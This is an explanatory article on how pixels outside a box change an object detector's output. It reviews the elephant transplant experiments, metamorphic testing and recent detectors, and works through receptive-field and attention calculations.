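# Non-local effects in object detectors: how the rest of an image changes a detection, and what this means for explaining it

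## What does an object detector report, and what is a non-local effect?

An object detector draws a rectangular box around each object it finds in an image and labels it, whereas an image classifier gives the whole image one label. In a photograph of a kitchen, a detector might find a person, a chair and two cups. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, list autonomous driving, robotics, surveillance and augmented reality among the uses of object detection. Current detectors are neural networks, and most learn from photographs in which people have already drawn and labelled the boxes.

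The label an object detector gives a box often depends on pixels outside the box as well as those inside it. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room. At some of the elephant's positions, a cup and a book elsewhere in the room were no longer detected. To see why this is odd, we need to know what a detector outputs and how it computes that output.

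### From image to list

Each detection that a detector outputs consists of a box, a class and a confidence score. Four numbers define the box, for instance its centre coordinates, width and height. The class usually comes from a fixed list. This list has 80 entries in COCO, the photograph collection researchers most often use to compare detectors, and 20 in the older PASCAL VOC. The score, usually between 0 and 1, ranks the detection against others. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) represents the whole output for an image as a set of K triples (class, box, score), where K varies from image to image.

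That short list comes from a much longer one. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) gives the numbers for an image of 1000 by 600 pixels. A convolutional network, which is a stack of small filters that slide across the image, turns it into a coarse grid of about 60 by 40 positions, each holding a list of numbers that summarise the image around that point. Each position has nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, for a total of roughly 20,000. For each anchor, a small network outputs a score for how likely the box is to hold an object of any kind, plus four corrections that shift and stretch the box to fit better.

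The boxes at this stage are internal candidates. Thresholds and duplicate removal later determine which ones the detector reports. Most candidates contain nothing of interest, and dozens of the others may cover the same dog. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these duplicates. It keeps the candidate with the highest score, deletes every other candidate that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats the process with the candidates that are left. In Faster R-CNN, a first round of NMS leaves about 2,000 candidates. The top 300 go on to a second stage, which scores each one against every class and adjusts its box again. A second round of NMS removes the remaining duplicates, and a confidence threshold removes boxes that score too low to report.

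Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if two boxes are each 90 pixels wide and 60 high, and one is 30 pixels to the right of the other, they share an area of 60 × 60 = 3,600 pixels. Each box has an area of 5,400, so together they cover 5,400 + 5,400 − 3,600 = 7,200, and the IoU is 3,600 / 7,200 = 0.5. Borji (2020), in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, shows that two boxes of equal size must share a fraction 2γ/(1 + γ) of their area to reach an IoU of γ. That is two-thirds, rather than half, for an IoU of 0.5, and about 82 per cent for the 0.7 that Faster R-CNN uses in its first round of NMS.

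Suppose four candidates are left for a photograph of two dogs. One dog has a box with a score of 0.92 and a second box, almost on top of the first, with a score of 0.88. The other dog has a box labelled "dog" at 0.61 and one labelled "cat" at 0.30. A threshold of 0.5 removes the "cat" box, NMS removes the 0.88 box, and the detector reports two dogs.

In this last stage, a small change in score can remove an object from the output. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the detector discards a box whose score falls from 0.52 to 0.48. NMS also compares candidates with one another, so whether it keeps a box depends on the scores of neighbouring boxes as well as the box's own.

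The score itself can also hide more than one thing. In YOLO, a detector that Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, introduced, the training target for a box's confidence is

Pr(Object) × IoU,

the probability that the box holds an object times the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. Multiplying by the probability of a class, given that there is an object, produces the final score: Pr(Class) × IoU. A low score may therefore mean doubt about what the thing is, or doubt about where its edges are. Other detectors define their scores differently, so a 0.6 from one is not comparable with a 0.6 from another.

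### Three families of detector

Faster R-CNN is the standard example of a two-stage detector: one stage proposes candidates, the other classifies and refines them.

One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes in a single pass. The original YOLO divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicted two boxes per cell, 98 in all. Such detectors were faster than two-stage detectors and used to be somewhat less accurate, though according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) the accuracy gap has narrowed considerably.

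The third family uses transformers, networks in which each part of the input can exchange information with every other part. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced its first member, DETR, which has 100 prediction slots. Each slot returns either a detection or "no object". Training matches every real object to exactly one slot, so the slots learn not to duplicate one another and DETR needs no NMS. When Carion and colleagues ran NMS on DETR's final output, accuracy fell slightly because NMS deleted some correct detections. *Deformable DETR* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2020) describes a successor in which each element draws on only a few sampled points of the image, and *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another, built for real-time use.

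Some detectors in one family now use techniques from another. Jocher and colleagues report that most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on NMS, but their own one-stage detector, YOLO26, does not use it by default and returns at most 300 detections per image. YOLO26 also has an optional second output that produces 8,400 candidates and filters them with NMS. This output is typically a little more accurate.

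### Hits, misses and average precision

Researchers grade a detector by comparing its detections with boxes that people drew. The usual procedure, as Borji describes it, handles one class at a time. It sorts all detections of that class, across all test images, by score. Starting from the highest score, it pairs each detection with the real object it overlaps most. The detection is a true positive if the IoU reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5, and no earlier detection has been matched to that object. Otherwise it is a false positive. A real object with no true positive is a missed detection. A dog labelled "cat" can therefore count as two errors, a false positive for cats and a missed detection for dogs.

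Average precision (AP) summarizes that sorted list in one number. Precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Suppose the test images contain two dogs and the detector makes three "dog" detections. The highest-scoring one is right, the next is wrong and the last is right. Precision is 1 when recall reaches 1/2, and 2/3 when recall reaches 1. In its simplest form, AP is the mean of these two precisions, 0.83. Benchmarks smooth the precision-recall curve in slightly different ways, and Borji complains that existing explanations of AP disagree. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. On COCO it is also averaged over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95, and many authors call the result "AP".

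Detectors have improved a lot by this measure. DETR scored between 42 and 45 on COCO in 2020, depending on the version. Jocher and colleagues report 57.5 for the largest YOLO26, and Robinson and colleagues claim that the largest RF-DETR is the first real-time detector to score above 60. *YOLO26* (2026) lists that RF-DETR model at 59.9, using figures from a leaderboard run by Roboflow, the company that developed RF-DETR.

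However, AP does not show why a detector made a particular detection. If chairs appear next to tables in both the training and test images, a detector that relies on the table to find the chair will score well. Good results on one benchmark also may not carry over to other datasets. Robinson and colleagues found that strong COCO detectors such as YOLOv8 generalise poorly to datasets with different statistics. They attributed this to architectures and training schedules tuned to COCO, and did not test whether the detectors relied on an object's surroundings.

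### Changes from outside the box

An object's context is everything in the image outside it, including the background, the other objects and their layout. *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2022) uses the word in the same broad sense.

A non-local effect is a change in a detection caused by a change to pixels outside its box. We can test for one by running the same detector on two images of the same size that are identical inside the box but differ somewhere outside it. If the detection's class, score or edges change, or the detection disappears, the pixels outside the box must have caused it. A new detection can also be a non-local effect, such as a false positive that appears on an unedited stretch of wall after someone edits the far side of the room.

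The condition about size is needed because many detectors rescale their input. Faster R-CNN resizes every image until its shorter side measures 600 pixels, so cropping a photograph tightly around an object removes the surroundings but also magnifies the object, and either change could affect the detection. Scores can also differ in the third decimal for trivial reasons, so an experimenter has to decide how large a difference counts.

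Occlusion can also change a detection, but it is a local effect. If someone pastes a suitcase over the legs of a chair and the detector no longer finds the chair, the reason may simply be that the suitcase hides the legs, which changes the pixels inside the chair's box. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore separately counted the cases in which the pasted object covered none of the original boxes, and some detections changed even then.

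Boxes are rectangles and most objects are not, so a box usually contains some pixels that do not belong to the object. These pixels are context, but the effect of changing them is not non-local. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested YOLOv3, a 2018 version of YOLO, on an image in which it had labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". When they blacked out everything outside the box, the label stayed "zebra". When they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that were not cat, it became "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, it became "dog". The cat's own pixels stayed the same throughout. Only the change from "cat" to "dog" was a non-local effect, because the change from "zebra" to "cat" came from pixels inside the box. One image cannot show how often this happens.

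Some non-local effects are legitimate, because an object's surroundings can contain real evidence about it, called useful context, that a detector is right to use. Kayhan and van Gemert note that the surroundings are an important cue in MRI images, for example. Redmon and colleagues found that YOLO's rate of false positives on background was less than half that of Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, and attributed this to YOLO's access to the whole image.

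Context bias is a learned reliance on surroundings that accompany a class in the training data but do not define it. For example, a detector that finds a chair beside a table but misses it on a football field has learned to rely on where chairs are usually photographed. Interference occurs when content outside the object disturbs the detection despite having no relation to the object, not even a statistical one, as the random noise did with the cat.

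A toy experiment by Kayhan and van Gemert produced all three. They put a small picture of a pullover or a shirt in the top-left quarter of an image, left the other three quarters black or filled them with other items of clothing, and trained small networks to tell pullover from shirt. With the black background, a network that took in the full image got 86.9 per cent right. When each class always appeared with the same surrounding items, in training and in testing, accuracy rose to 100 per cent. When the training images stayed the same but the surrounding items were swapped between the classes at test time, accuracy fell to zero. When the surrounding items were random from the start, leaving no association to learn, accuracy was 83.7 per cent, about three points lower than with the black background.

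Useful context, context bias and interference are all non-local effects when the pixels responsible lie outside the box. Only context bias and interference are faults, so showing that a detection depends on something outside its box does not show that anything is wrong with it. Useful context and context bias are hard to tell apart from a single result because the 100 per cent and the zero came from the same training images.

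### Explaining one detection

A single-detection explanation describes why the detector produced one particular detection. It is often a heat map (or saliency map), an image-sized map that scores how much each region contributed to the output. Many researchers call an account of a single output a "local explanation", but with detectors that phrase could also mean an explanation confined to one part of the image, and it is uncertain whether the explanation is confined in that way.

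Asking why a detector produced a box draws attention to the box itself, so a cause elsewhere in the image is easy to miss. Suppose a detector labels a dark smudge on a desk "mouse" because there is a keyboard next to it. Someone who asks why will look at the smudge, perhaps with a heat map laid over it, and may conclude that it has a mouse-like outline. They might then collect more pictures of smudges for the next round of training, when the detector needs pictures of keyboards without mice.

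## What happens when an unrelated object is pasted elsewhere in the image?

A simple way to look for non-local effects is to paste something into a photograph and run the detector again. Rosenfeld and colleagues called this "object transplanting". The COCO dataset includes an outline of each labelled object, so they could cut an object out of one photograph and paste it into another without changing any other pixel.

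### The living room

Rosenfeld and colleagues' best-known example uses a photograph of a man playing a video game on the edge of a shabby chair, which Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* also reproduced. The detector was a version of Faster R-CNN built on NASNet, a large convolutional network. In the original photograph, it found the person, the chair, a couch, a television and some books, among other things. The researchers then pasted an elephant from another photograph at a series of positions around the room.

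"The Elephant in the Room" shows a detector's output with an elephant pasted at eleven positions in an image. The detector missed the elephant at five of them. When it did detect something there, the label depended on the position. It labeled the elephant a chair at one position, and Quanta Magazine mentions a sheep. Detections of objects that the elephant did not overlap also changed. The detector missed a cup when the elephant was at two of the positions and a book when it was at five, and at one position it labeled the chair a couch.

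Only the changes in how the other objects were detected are clearly non-local. The elephant's box also contained some of the living room around the elephant, and this background changed whenever the elephant moved, so pixels inside the box may have caused a new label for the elephant.

### Random pairs, and copies within one image

Rosenfeld and colleagues concede that the elephant may seem contrived, so they repeated the procedure with random pairs of COCO photographs. They took a random object from one photograph and moved it across the other in steps of 10 pixels, producing about a thousand edited images per pair. They dropped pairs whose object was so large that it could hardly move, or so small that only its context made it recognisable.

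They ran five detectors from the public TensorFlow Object Detection API on these images: two versions of Faster R-CNN, two versions of Mask R-CNN (a related detector that also outlines each object), and SSD MobileNet, a light one-stage detector. The detectors' mAP on COCO ranged from 21 to 43, with the NASNet detector scoring highest.

When Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted a keyboard into a photograph of hot dogs on a table, the NASNet detector found the keyboard, but labelled a partly hidden hot dog both "sandwich" and "doughnut", and labelled the visible part of a small sign "book". With the keyboard elsewhere, it reported a couch under the table, and in another case it labelled the left hot dog "teddy bear". In a different photograph, a pasted bear led the same detector to report a kite, a knife and a mobile phone. These cases are extreme because Rosenfeld and colleagues chose which edited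 images to show by ranking them by how many new classes the detector reported. Several also involve occlusion.

A detector might fail on such images because the two classes never appeared together in its training images. Rosenfeld and colleagues think it should handle them anyway, because it is unreasonable to expect training images for every pair of classes, and people can recognise objects out of context, though more slowly. They also copied an object to another place in the same photograph, which added no new class to the scene. The NASNet detector still made new errors on the four photographs they show. It labelled the foot of a cow "remote" when the foot was near a television. It labelled the bottom of a plant "handbag" or "cup" when something hid part of the plant and a person's hand was nearby.

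So these errors do not require an unfamiliar pair of classes. However, the ones Rosenfeld and colleagues describe here involve fragments of objects or partly hidden objects. The cup in the living room is stronger evidence that a transplanted object can change the detection of something it does not touch.

### How often do the original detections change?

To estimate how common the effects are, Rosenfeld and colleagues took 29 images and moved a transplant across each in steps of 5 pixels. For every placement, they matched the boxes in the edited image with those in the original. Two boxes could match only if their classes agreed, and of all the possible pairings they chose the one with the largest total IoU. The match score is

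S = (sum of the IoUs of the matched boxes) / max(N_new − 1, N_old),

where N_old is the number of detections in the original image and N_new the number in the edited one. Subtracting 1 allows for the detection of the transplant itself. If every original box reappears in the same place with the same label, and the detector reports the transplant once, S is 1. Lost, relabelled or shifted boxes lower it.

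A placement counts as affected if the match falls short of a threshold τ. These are the average percentages of affected placements:

| Placements counted | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.95 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| All, ignoring class labels | 6.6 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| Transplant covers at most 20% of any original box | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
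| Transplant covers no original box | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9.0 | 22.4 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the transplant changed the original detections in 20.6 per cent of all placements, but in only 4.5 per cent of those where it covered none of the original boxes. Most of the changes therefore seem to come from occlusion, which is a local effect. Distance may also explain part of the drop, because a transplant that covers no boxes tends to be farther from the other objects. The changes that occurred without any overlap are the evidence for non-local effects, since the pixels inside the original boxes were the same as before.

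In the row that ignores class labels, the rate at 0.5 is 15.9 per cent instead of 20.6, so in a little under a quarter of the affected placements the detector kept the box but changed its label.

A very small shift is enough to produce the figures at 0.99. If a box 100 pixels wide moves one pixel sideways, its IoU with the old box is 99/101, or 0.98. At 0.95, a shift of three pixels is enough (97/103 = 0.94). Few users of a detector would care about either shift. Rosenfeld and colleagues also give no baseline, such as how far the boxes move after a trivial edit, so we cannot tell how much of the 22.4 per cent is jitter that almost any change would cause.

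A placement can also count as affected when none of the original detections has changed. Suppose the original image has four detections, all four are unchanged, and the detector reports the transplant twice, once as an elephant and once as a chair. N_new is then 6, the denominator is 5, and S is 4/5, so the placement counts as affected at a threshold of 0.95. At a threshold of 0.5 the problem is minor, because it would occur only if the surplus boxes outnumbered the original ones.

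The formula can also count a placement as unaffected when there was a non-local effect. Suppose the detector misses the transplant, as it often missed the elephant, and reports a nonexistent chair on the far side of the room. The new chair is a non-local effect, but the formula allows for one extra detection, the transplant, and the chair is counted in its place. N_new is 5, the denominator is 4, and S is 1.

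A bigger difficulty is that Rosenfeld and colleagues define τ in two ways. In the text, τ is a threshold on S, a score for the whole image. In the caption of their table, it is the overlap that two boxes of the same class need to match, and a placement is affected if the detection of any original object changes. If one of ten detections disappears and the other nine stay the same, S is 9/10. At a threshold of 0.5, this placement counts as unaffected under the text's definition but affected under the caption's. The 4.5 per cent could therefore cover only placements where the detector lost, moved or relabelled a large part of the scene, or it could cover every placement where the detection of at least one original object changed. Rosenfeld and colleagues also do not say which detectors the percentages describe. The 4.5 per cent is decent evidence that non-local effects occurred without any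 overlap, but I would not treat it as a general rate.

### A larger test on eight detectors

Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, ran a much larger test of the same effect. Metamorphic testing is a way to find software faults without knowing the correct output. The tester changes the input and checks whether an expected relation holds between the old output and the new one. Wang and Su inserted an object into an image and checked whether the detections of all the other objects stayed the same. They tested commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and four detectors from the same TensorFlow collection that Rosenfeld and colleagues used.

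Unlike an elephant in a living room, each inserted object belonged to a class already present in the photograph. It was the average size of that class's objects in the photograph and did not overlap any existing object. Even so, 38,345 of 292,206 edited images, about 13 per cent, failed the test. Each detector's failure rate was between 10.5 and 15.6 per cent.

The 13 per cent is somewhat too high because of how Wang and Su generated the images. When their program found a placement that caused a failure, it slid the object towards the middle of the scene and added only the positions where the failure persisted. This added 9,386 images, all of them failures. Without them, 28,959 of 282,820 images failed, or 10.2 per cent.

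Most placements were also deliberately close to an existing object. In a preliminary trial with a pasted bird, detection failed in 2,529 of 14,850 images (17 per cent) when the bird was near another object, and in 1,454 (10 per cent) when its position was random. Distance therefore matters, which supports the suspicion that occlusion is not the only reason for the drop in the table above.

Wang and Su's 10 per cent and Rosenfeld and colleagues' 4.5 per cent measure different things. Wang and Su ignored small shifts of a box but counted any other difference between the two lists of detections as a failure, even a single lost or added detection. They checked about 800 of the failures by hand and found only missed objects and detections of things that were not there, with no relabelled objects like the chair that became a couch. In many of these failures, a slight disturbance could have pushed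 a score from just above the reporting threshold to below it, but this is hard to know because Wang and Su did not report how far the scores fell.

Wang and Su also retrained one detector on a mix of ordinary images and images that had caused failures. Its mAP on 100 driving photographs rose to 10.5, compared with 9.3 after further training on ordinary images alone. Adding edited images without checking that they caused failures lowered mAP to 8.6. They left testing whether the retrained detector was less sensitive to inserted objects for future work.

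*Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (2019) describes a transplanting test for image classifiers that replaces the main object in one image with an object from another. Because a classifier gives no boxes, this test cannot separate a change to the object from a change elsewhere.

### Feature interference and the binding problem

Rosenfeld and colleagues list several possible causes. The pasted object may partly occlude other objects or make the image unlike anything in the training set. The detector may also have learned to use context, so that a nearby keyboard makes it more likely to detect a person. Networks that shrink the image step by step can react strongly to small shifts. NMS may also start a chain reaction in which the loss of one box releases another that it had suppressed.

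Rosenfeld and colleagues think that feature interference is perhaps the root of most of what they saw, and that the apparent effects of occlusion and context are special cases of it. A detector classifies an object from numbers that summarise part of the image, and in feature interference these numbers also carry information from whatever surrounds the object.

Their main evidence for interference is the partly visible cat that YOLOv3 labelled "dog" when random noise surrounded its box. YOLOv3 based the label on a single cell of its feature grid, so the noise must have altered the contents of that cell. This shows that interference can happen, but not that it made the cup disappear from the living room. A cat surrounded by noise is also much less like an ordinary photograph than a living room with an elephant is.

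Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested text recognition by pasting a keyboard into a photograph that contained a sign and uploading two versions to Google's Vision service. The service read the sign as "dog bi" with the keyboard in one place and "La Cop" with it in another, though the keyboard was far from the sign both times. They call the experiment preliminary and do not report what the service read in the unedited photograph, so the sign may have been hard to read even without the keyboard.

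They connect feature interference with the binding problem, a much older question about how a visual system keeps track of which features belong to which object. In an example from Quanta Magazine, people who glimpse a circle and a square, one red and one blue, often mix up the colours. However, they also tend to notice that they are unsure, and on a second look they attend to the colour of the shape in question.

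The detectors that Rosenfeld and colleagues tested process an image in a single pass, from the pixels to the output. Tsotsos told Quanta that by the top of such a network "you have everything connected to everything", so a feature at any location could interfere with any output. In selective tuning, his theory of human vision, the strongest signal from a first pass travels back down through the visual system and dampens the features around the object of interest, so the next pass carries a cleaner signal. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that a similar mechanism would reduce many of the failures, but they did not build one.

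The binding argument is plausible, but the paper does not separate interference from learned context, and the two would need different remedies. If a detector has learned that keyboards go with people, better training data might help. If any strong pattern disturbs its features, the network itself may have to change. Rosenfeld and colleagues do not report a control that could test this, such as pasting in a plain grey patch with the same outline as the elephant. If the patch disrupted detection of the cup as much as the elephant did, that would point to interference, because there is no reason for a detector to associate grey patches with missing cups.

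### Are the edited images too strange?

The grey patch would also help address an objection that Rosenfeld and colleagues raise. An object cut out along its outline and pasted elsewhere has an abrupt edge of a kind that is rare in photographs. Perhaps this edge, rather than the elephant, disrupted the detector. That would still be a non-local effect, since an edge on one side of the room would have made the detector miss a cup on the other, but it would matter less in practice because ordinary photographs don't contain pasted objects.

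*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) later used better editing, moving objects onto new backgrounds with five degrees of blending, from raw copy-and-paste to heavy smoothing. Less compatible backgrounds led to more missed objects at every degree, though the size of the effect varied. This is only indirect evidence about the elephant problem, which concerns the objects already in the image, because the experiments measured how a new background affects the pasted object.

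*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes the reverse edit, in which researchers removed seals from photographs and filled the gaps with realistic ice. The detector, YOLOv9, usually reported nothing there afterwards, but sometimes removing one seal raised the confidence score of another seal in the same image. This effect is hard to attribute to the edges of a cut-out, since no object was pasted in, although the researchers do not report how often it happened.

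*MObI* (2025) provides a counter-example from driving scenes. It used an image generator to replace 372 objects with realistic versions of the same objects, taken from other moments in the recording, and the boxes of the untouched objects remained almost identical. This was a gentler test than a transplant, because each object replaced itself in a place where it belonged, and the detector also had laser measurements of distance. But the result is a reason to be careful with the claim in Quanta Magazine that a car might fail to detect a pedestrian after passing a turkey on the roadside. The elephant experiments used single photographs and general-purpose detectors, not a driving system.

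Unusual combinations of objects could affect detection separately from sharp edges. Wang and Su's result suggests that an unusual combination is not necessary for the effect, since the inserted objects belonged to classes already in the picture, but it may still make detection worse. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared unedited COCO photographs in which an object appears with typical or untypical neighbours, and found that current models score 5 to 11 percentage points lower on the untypical ones. However, these are different photographs, so they may differ in more than the neighbours.

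### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

All the detectors in the elephant experiments date from 2018 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of those experiments on detectors from 2025 or 2026. Two recent studies include tests similar to parts of the original protocol.

Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, used an image generator to paint unusual objects into street scenes and tested whether open-vocabulary detectors found them. These detectors search for whatever the user describes in words, and learn from far more varied data than COCO. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO, one of the strongest detectors in the test, missed 582 of 3,539 painted objects. The misses were concentrated in the same few scenes whatever was painted there, and location mattered more than the kind of object.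 This resembles the elephant, which was detected in some parts of the room and missed in others. The comparison covers only the inserted objects, so it doesn't show whether detections in the rest of the scene changed.

One test by Zlotnikov and colleagues more closely resembles copying an object within one image. They moved one object within its own photograph, kept it clear of the other labelled objects, and filled the hole with matching background. They did this for 1,355 photographs and ran five detectors, including YOLO26, RF-DETR and D-FINE, a recent real-time transformer detector. The table shows how much the number of missed objects changed relative to the original photographs.

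| Detector | Moved object only | All objects in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | +40.7% | +8.2% |
| D-FINE | +20.7% | +3.5% |
| RF-DETR | +12.0% | +2.5% |
| Deformable DETR | +8.9% | +1.9% |
| YOLO26 | −0.2% | +2.5% |

Four of the five detectors missed the moved object more often, and Faster R-CNN, the oldest design, had the largest increase. The percentages are relative to each detector's own number of misses, so they don't reliably rank the detectors.

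To measure non-local effects, we need the results for objects that stayed in place, but Zlotnikov and colleagues do not report these separately, and their column for all objects includes the moved one. However, YOLO26 missed the moved objects no more often than before, while its total number of misses rose by 2.5 per cent, so the additional misses must be among the objects that stayed in place.

This would be a non-local effect in a 2026 detector, but the hole left by the moved object may have overlapped its neighbours' boxes, in which case filling it changed pixels inside them. The rise is also small. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest trusting an effect only if it is well above a conservative margin of 1.96/√N, which is about 5 per cent for 1,355 photographs.

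## How does information from distant pixels reach a detection?

If an elephant on one side of a room changes the detection of a cup on the other, some step in the detector must carry information between them. Convolution can do this in nearly every detector, attention can do it in transformers, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) can do it after the network has scored its candidates. Some of these routes weaken with distance and others do not, which affects how plausibly each one explains a particular error.

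### Convolution

A convolutional layer computes each output, called a unit, from a small window of the layer below, often three positions wide and three high. The next layer does the same with those outputs, so the region of the image that can influence a unit, called its receptive field, grows from layer to layer.

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for the width of the receptive field:

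r(l−1) = s(l) × r(l) + k(l) − s(l).

Here k(l) is the width of the window in layer l, and s(l) is the stride, the number of positions the window moves between one output and the next. r(l) is the number of positions in the output of layer l that feed the unit. The calculation starts with r = 1 at the unit and works back to the image.

In a network of three layers with 3 by 3 windows and a stride of 2, a unit in the third layer depends, along each axis, on 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 positions in the output of the second layer, 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 positions in the output of the first, and 2 × 7 + 1 = 15 pixels in the image. The receptive field is therefore 3 pixels wide after one layer, 7 after two and 15 after three. With a stride of 1, the widths would be 3, 5 and 7.

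Araujo and colleagues calculated the width for networks that detectors often use as a backbone, the part that turns the image into features:

| Network | Year | Receptive field (pixels) | Reach on each side (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 212 | about 106 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 483 | 241 |
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 1,027 | 513 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 2016 | 3,039 | 1,519 |

They note that in the most recent of these networks the receptive field usually covers the entire input image. That is less certain in a detector, which often takes a larger image than a classifier. In an image 1,000 pixels wide, a ResNet-101 unit at the left edge reaches only about halfway across. The receptive field would have to be 1,999 pixels wide for every unit to reach every column.

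Many networks have several paths from the image to the same unit, and the path with the widest receptive field determines how far away a pixel can be and still affect that unit. Some detectors use a feature pyramid, which passes coarse features from the deepest layers back to the finer feature maps used to detect small objects. A unit that helps detect a small cup can therefore have as wide a receptive field as one that helps detect a sofa.

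A pixel outside a unit's receptive field cannot influence that unit through convolution. This follows from how the layers connect.

### The effective receptive field

Pixels inside the receptive field have very unequal influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain this by the number of paths from each pixel to the unit. Consider a single row of pixels and three layers with windows 3 wide and a stride of 1. The receptive field is 7 pixels wide, and the numbers of paths from those pixels to the unit are

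1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1.

In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 7 × 7 = 49 paths and a corner pixel has one.

Luo and colleagues measured influence with a derivative, the rate at which the unit's value changes when the pixel changes by a tiny amount. If all the weights are equal, this derivative is proportional to the number of paths. As the number of layers n grows, the profile approaches a bell curve, or Gaussian, with a standard deviation of

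√(n(k² − 1)/12)

for windows of width k. With k = 3, a stack of 20 layers has a receptive field 41 pixels wide and a standard deviation of about 3.7 pixels. With 80 layers, the figures are 161 and 7.3. Four times as many layers make the receptive field about four times as wide but only double the spread of the influence.

Luo and colleagues call the region with a non-negligible influence on a unit the effective receptive field, but *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses the term for the whole region that could influence the unit.

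The derivation assumes simple networks with equal or random weights, so Luo and colleagues also examined trained ones. In a network that labels the pixels of street scenes, the full receptive field was 505 pixels wide. The effective receptive field was about 100 pixels in diameter before training and about 150 afterwards. A circle 150 pixels in diameter covers about 7 per cent of the full receptive field's area.

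Convolution should therefore make an object's immediate surroundings matter more than distant parts of the image. This fits Wang and Su's result that a pasted bird caused more failures when it was near another object. Distant effects are still possible, because the derivative describes only a tiny change to one pixel. Pasting in an elephant changes thousands of pixels by a large amount, and many weak influences can add up. The edge of the effective receptive field is also a convention. When testing their theory, Luo and colleagues excluded pixels with less than about 5 per cent of the central pixel's influence, so pixels outside the edge can still have a small effect.

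### Why cropped features still contain context

Two-stage detectors seem to remove the surroundings before they classify an object. Faster R-CNN computes one feature map for the whole image. For each candidate box, it then crops the matching part of the map and reduces it to a fixed-size grid, such as 7 by 7. This step is called region pooling, or RoI (region of interest) pooling.

Cropping the feature map to the box does not exclude the surrounding context, because each unit in the map has already combined information from its whole receptive field. Suppose a box is 160 pixels wide and the feature map has one position for every 16 pixels, so the crop is ten positions wide. If the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, a unit at the left edge of the crop uses information from up to 241 pixels to the left of the box, and even a unit in the middle uses information from about 160 pixels beyond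 each side.

Distant pixels matter less when judged by the effective receptive field. If its diameter is 150 pixels, the middle unit depends mostly on pixels inside the box, while a unit at the edge still takes about half of its information from outside. For a cup 32 pixels wide, the box covers about 6 per cent of a circle 150 pixels across. Pixels in the middle have the most influence, so the cup's share is larger than 6 per cent, but its surroundings may still contribute a lot.

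Cropping the image before it enters the network keeps the context out, and R-CNN, an ancestor of Faster R-CNN, worked this way. In a toy experiment with items of clothing, Kayhan and van Gemert found that a network that cropped features instead of the image scored 99.7 per cent when the surrounding items matched the training images and 1.8 per cent when those items were swapped.

That network had only two convolutional layers and two pooling layers. If each pooling layer used the usual 2 by 2 window, the network's receptive field was about 10 pixels wide, while each item of clothing in that dataset is 28 pixels wide. A strip a few pixels wide from the neighbouring items was apparently enough to override the pullover or shirt itself. So context can have a large effect even when the receptive field is small, if it predicts the label well enough.

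One-stage convolutional detectors, such as YOLOv3, skip the crop and predict directly from units in the feature map. Information from distant pixels can still reach a detection through the receptive field of the unit that predicts it.

### Attention

In a transformer, information can cross the whole image in one step. The network treats the image as a set of tokens, which in a detector are usually positions in a feature map. From each token's features, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer compares its query with the keys of all the tokens. The score for token j is

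s(j) = q · k(j) / √d,

where q · k(j) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and d is the length of each list. The softmax function turns the scores into weights,

w(j) = exp(s(j)) / Σ exp(s(i)),

and the output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose three tokens near a cup each have a score of 2, so each gets a third of the weight. Someone then pastes an elephant far from the cup, and its token has a score of 5. Since exp(5) is about 148.4 and exp(2) is about 7.4, the elephant's token gets 148.4 / (148.4 + 3 × 7.4) = 0.87 of the weight, and the tokens near the cup get about 0.04 each.

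The formula does not include distance. If the elephant's score had been −1 instead of 5, the elephant would have received less than 2 per cent of the weight from the same distance. The network usually adds a positional encoding, a code for each token's place in the image, and can learn to use it to favour nearby tokens, but it does not have to.

The weights also have to add up to 1, so any weight the elephant gains comes from the tokens near the cup. This can disturb the result even if the elephant's value contains nothing relevant to cups. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can exploit this with a patch whose key matches almost every query.

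Real detectors weaken the effect somewhat because they run several sets of attention weights, called heads, in parallel and add the output to the token's existing features instead of replacing them.

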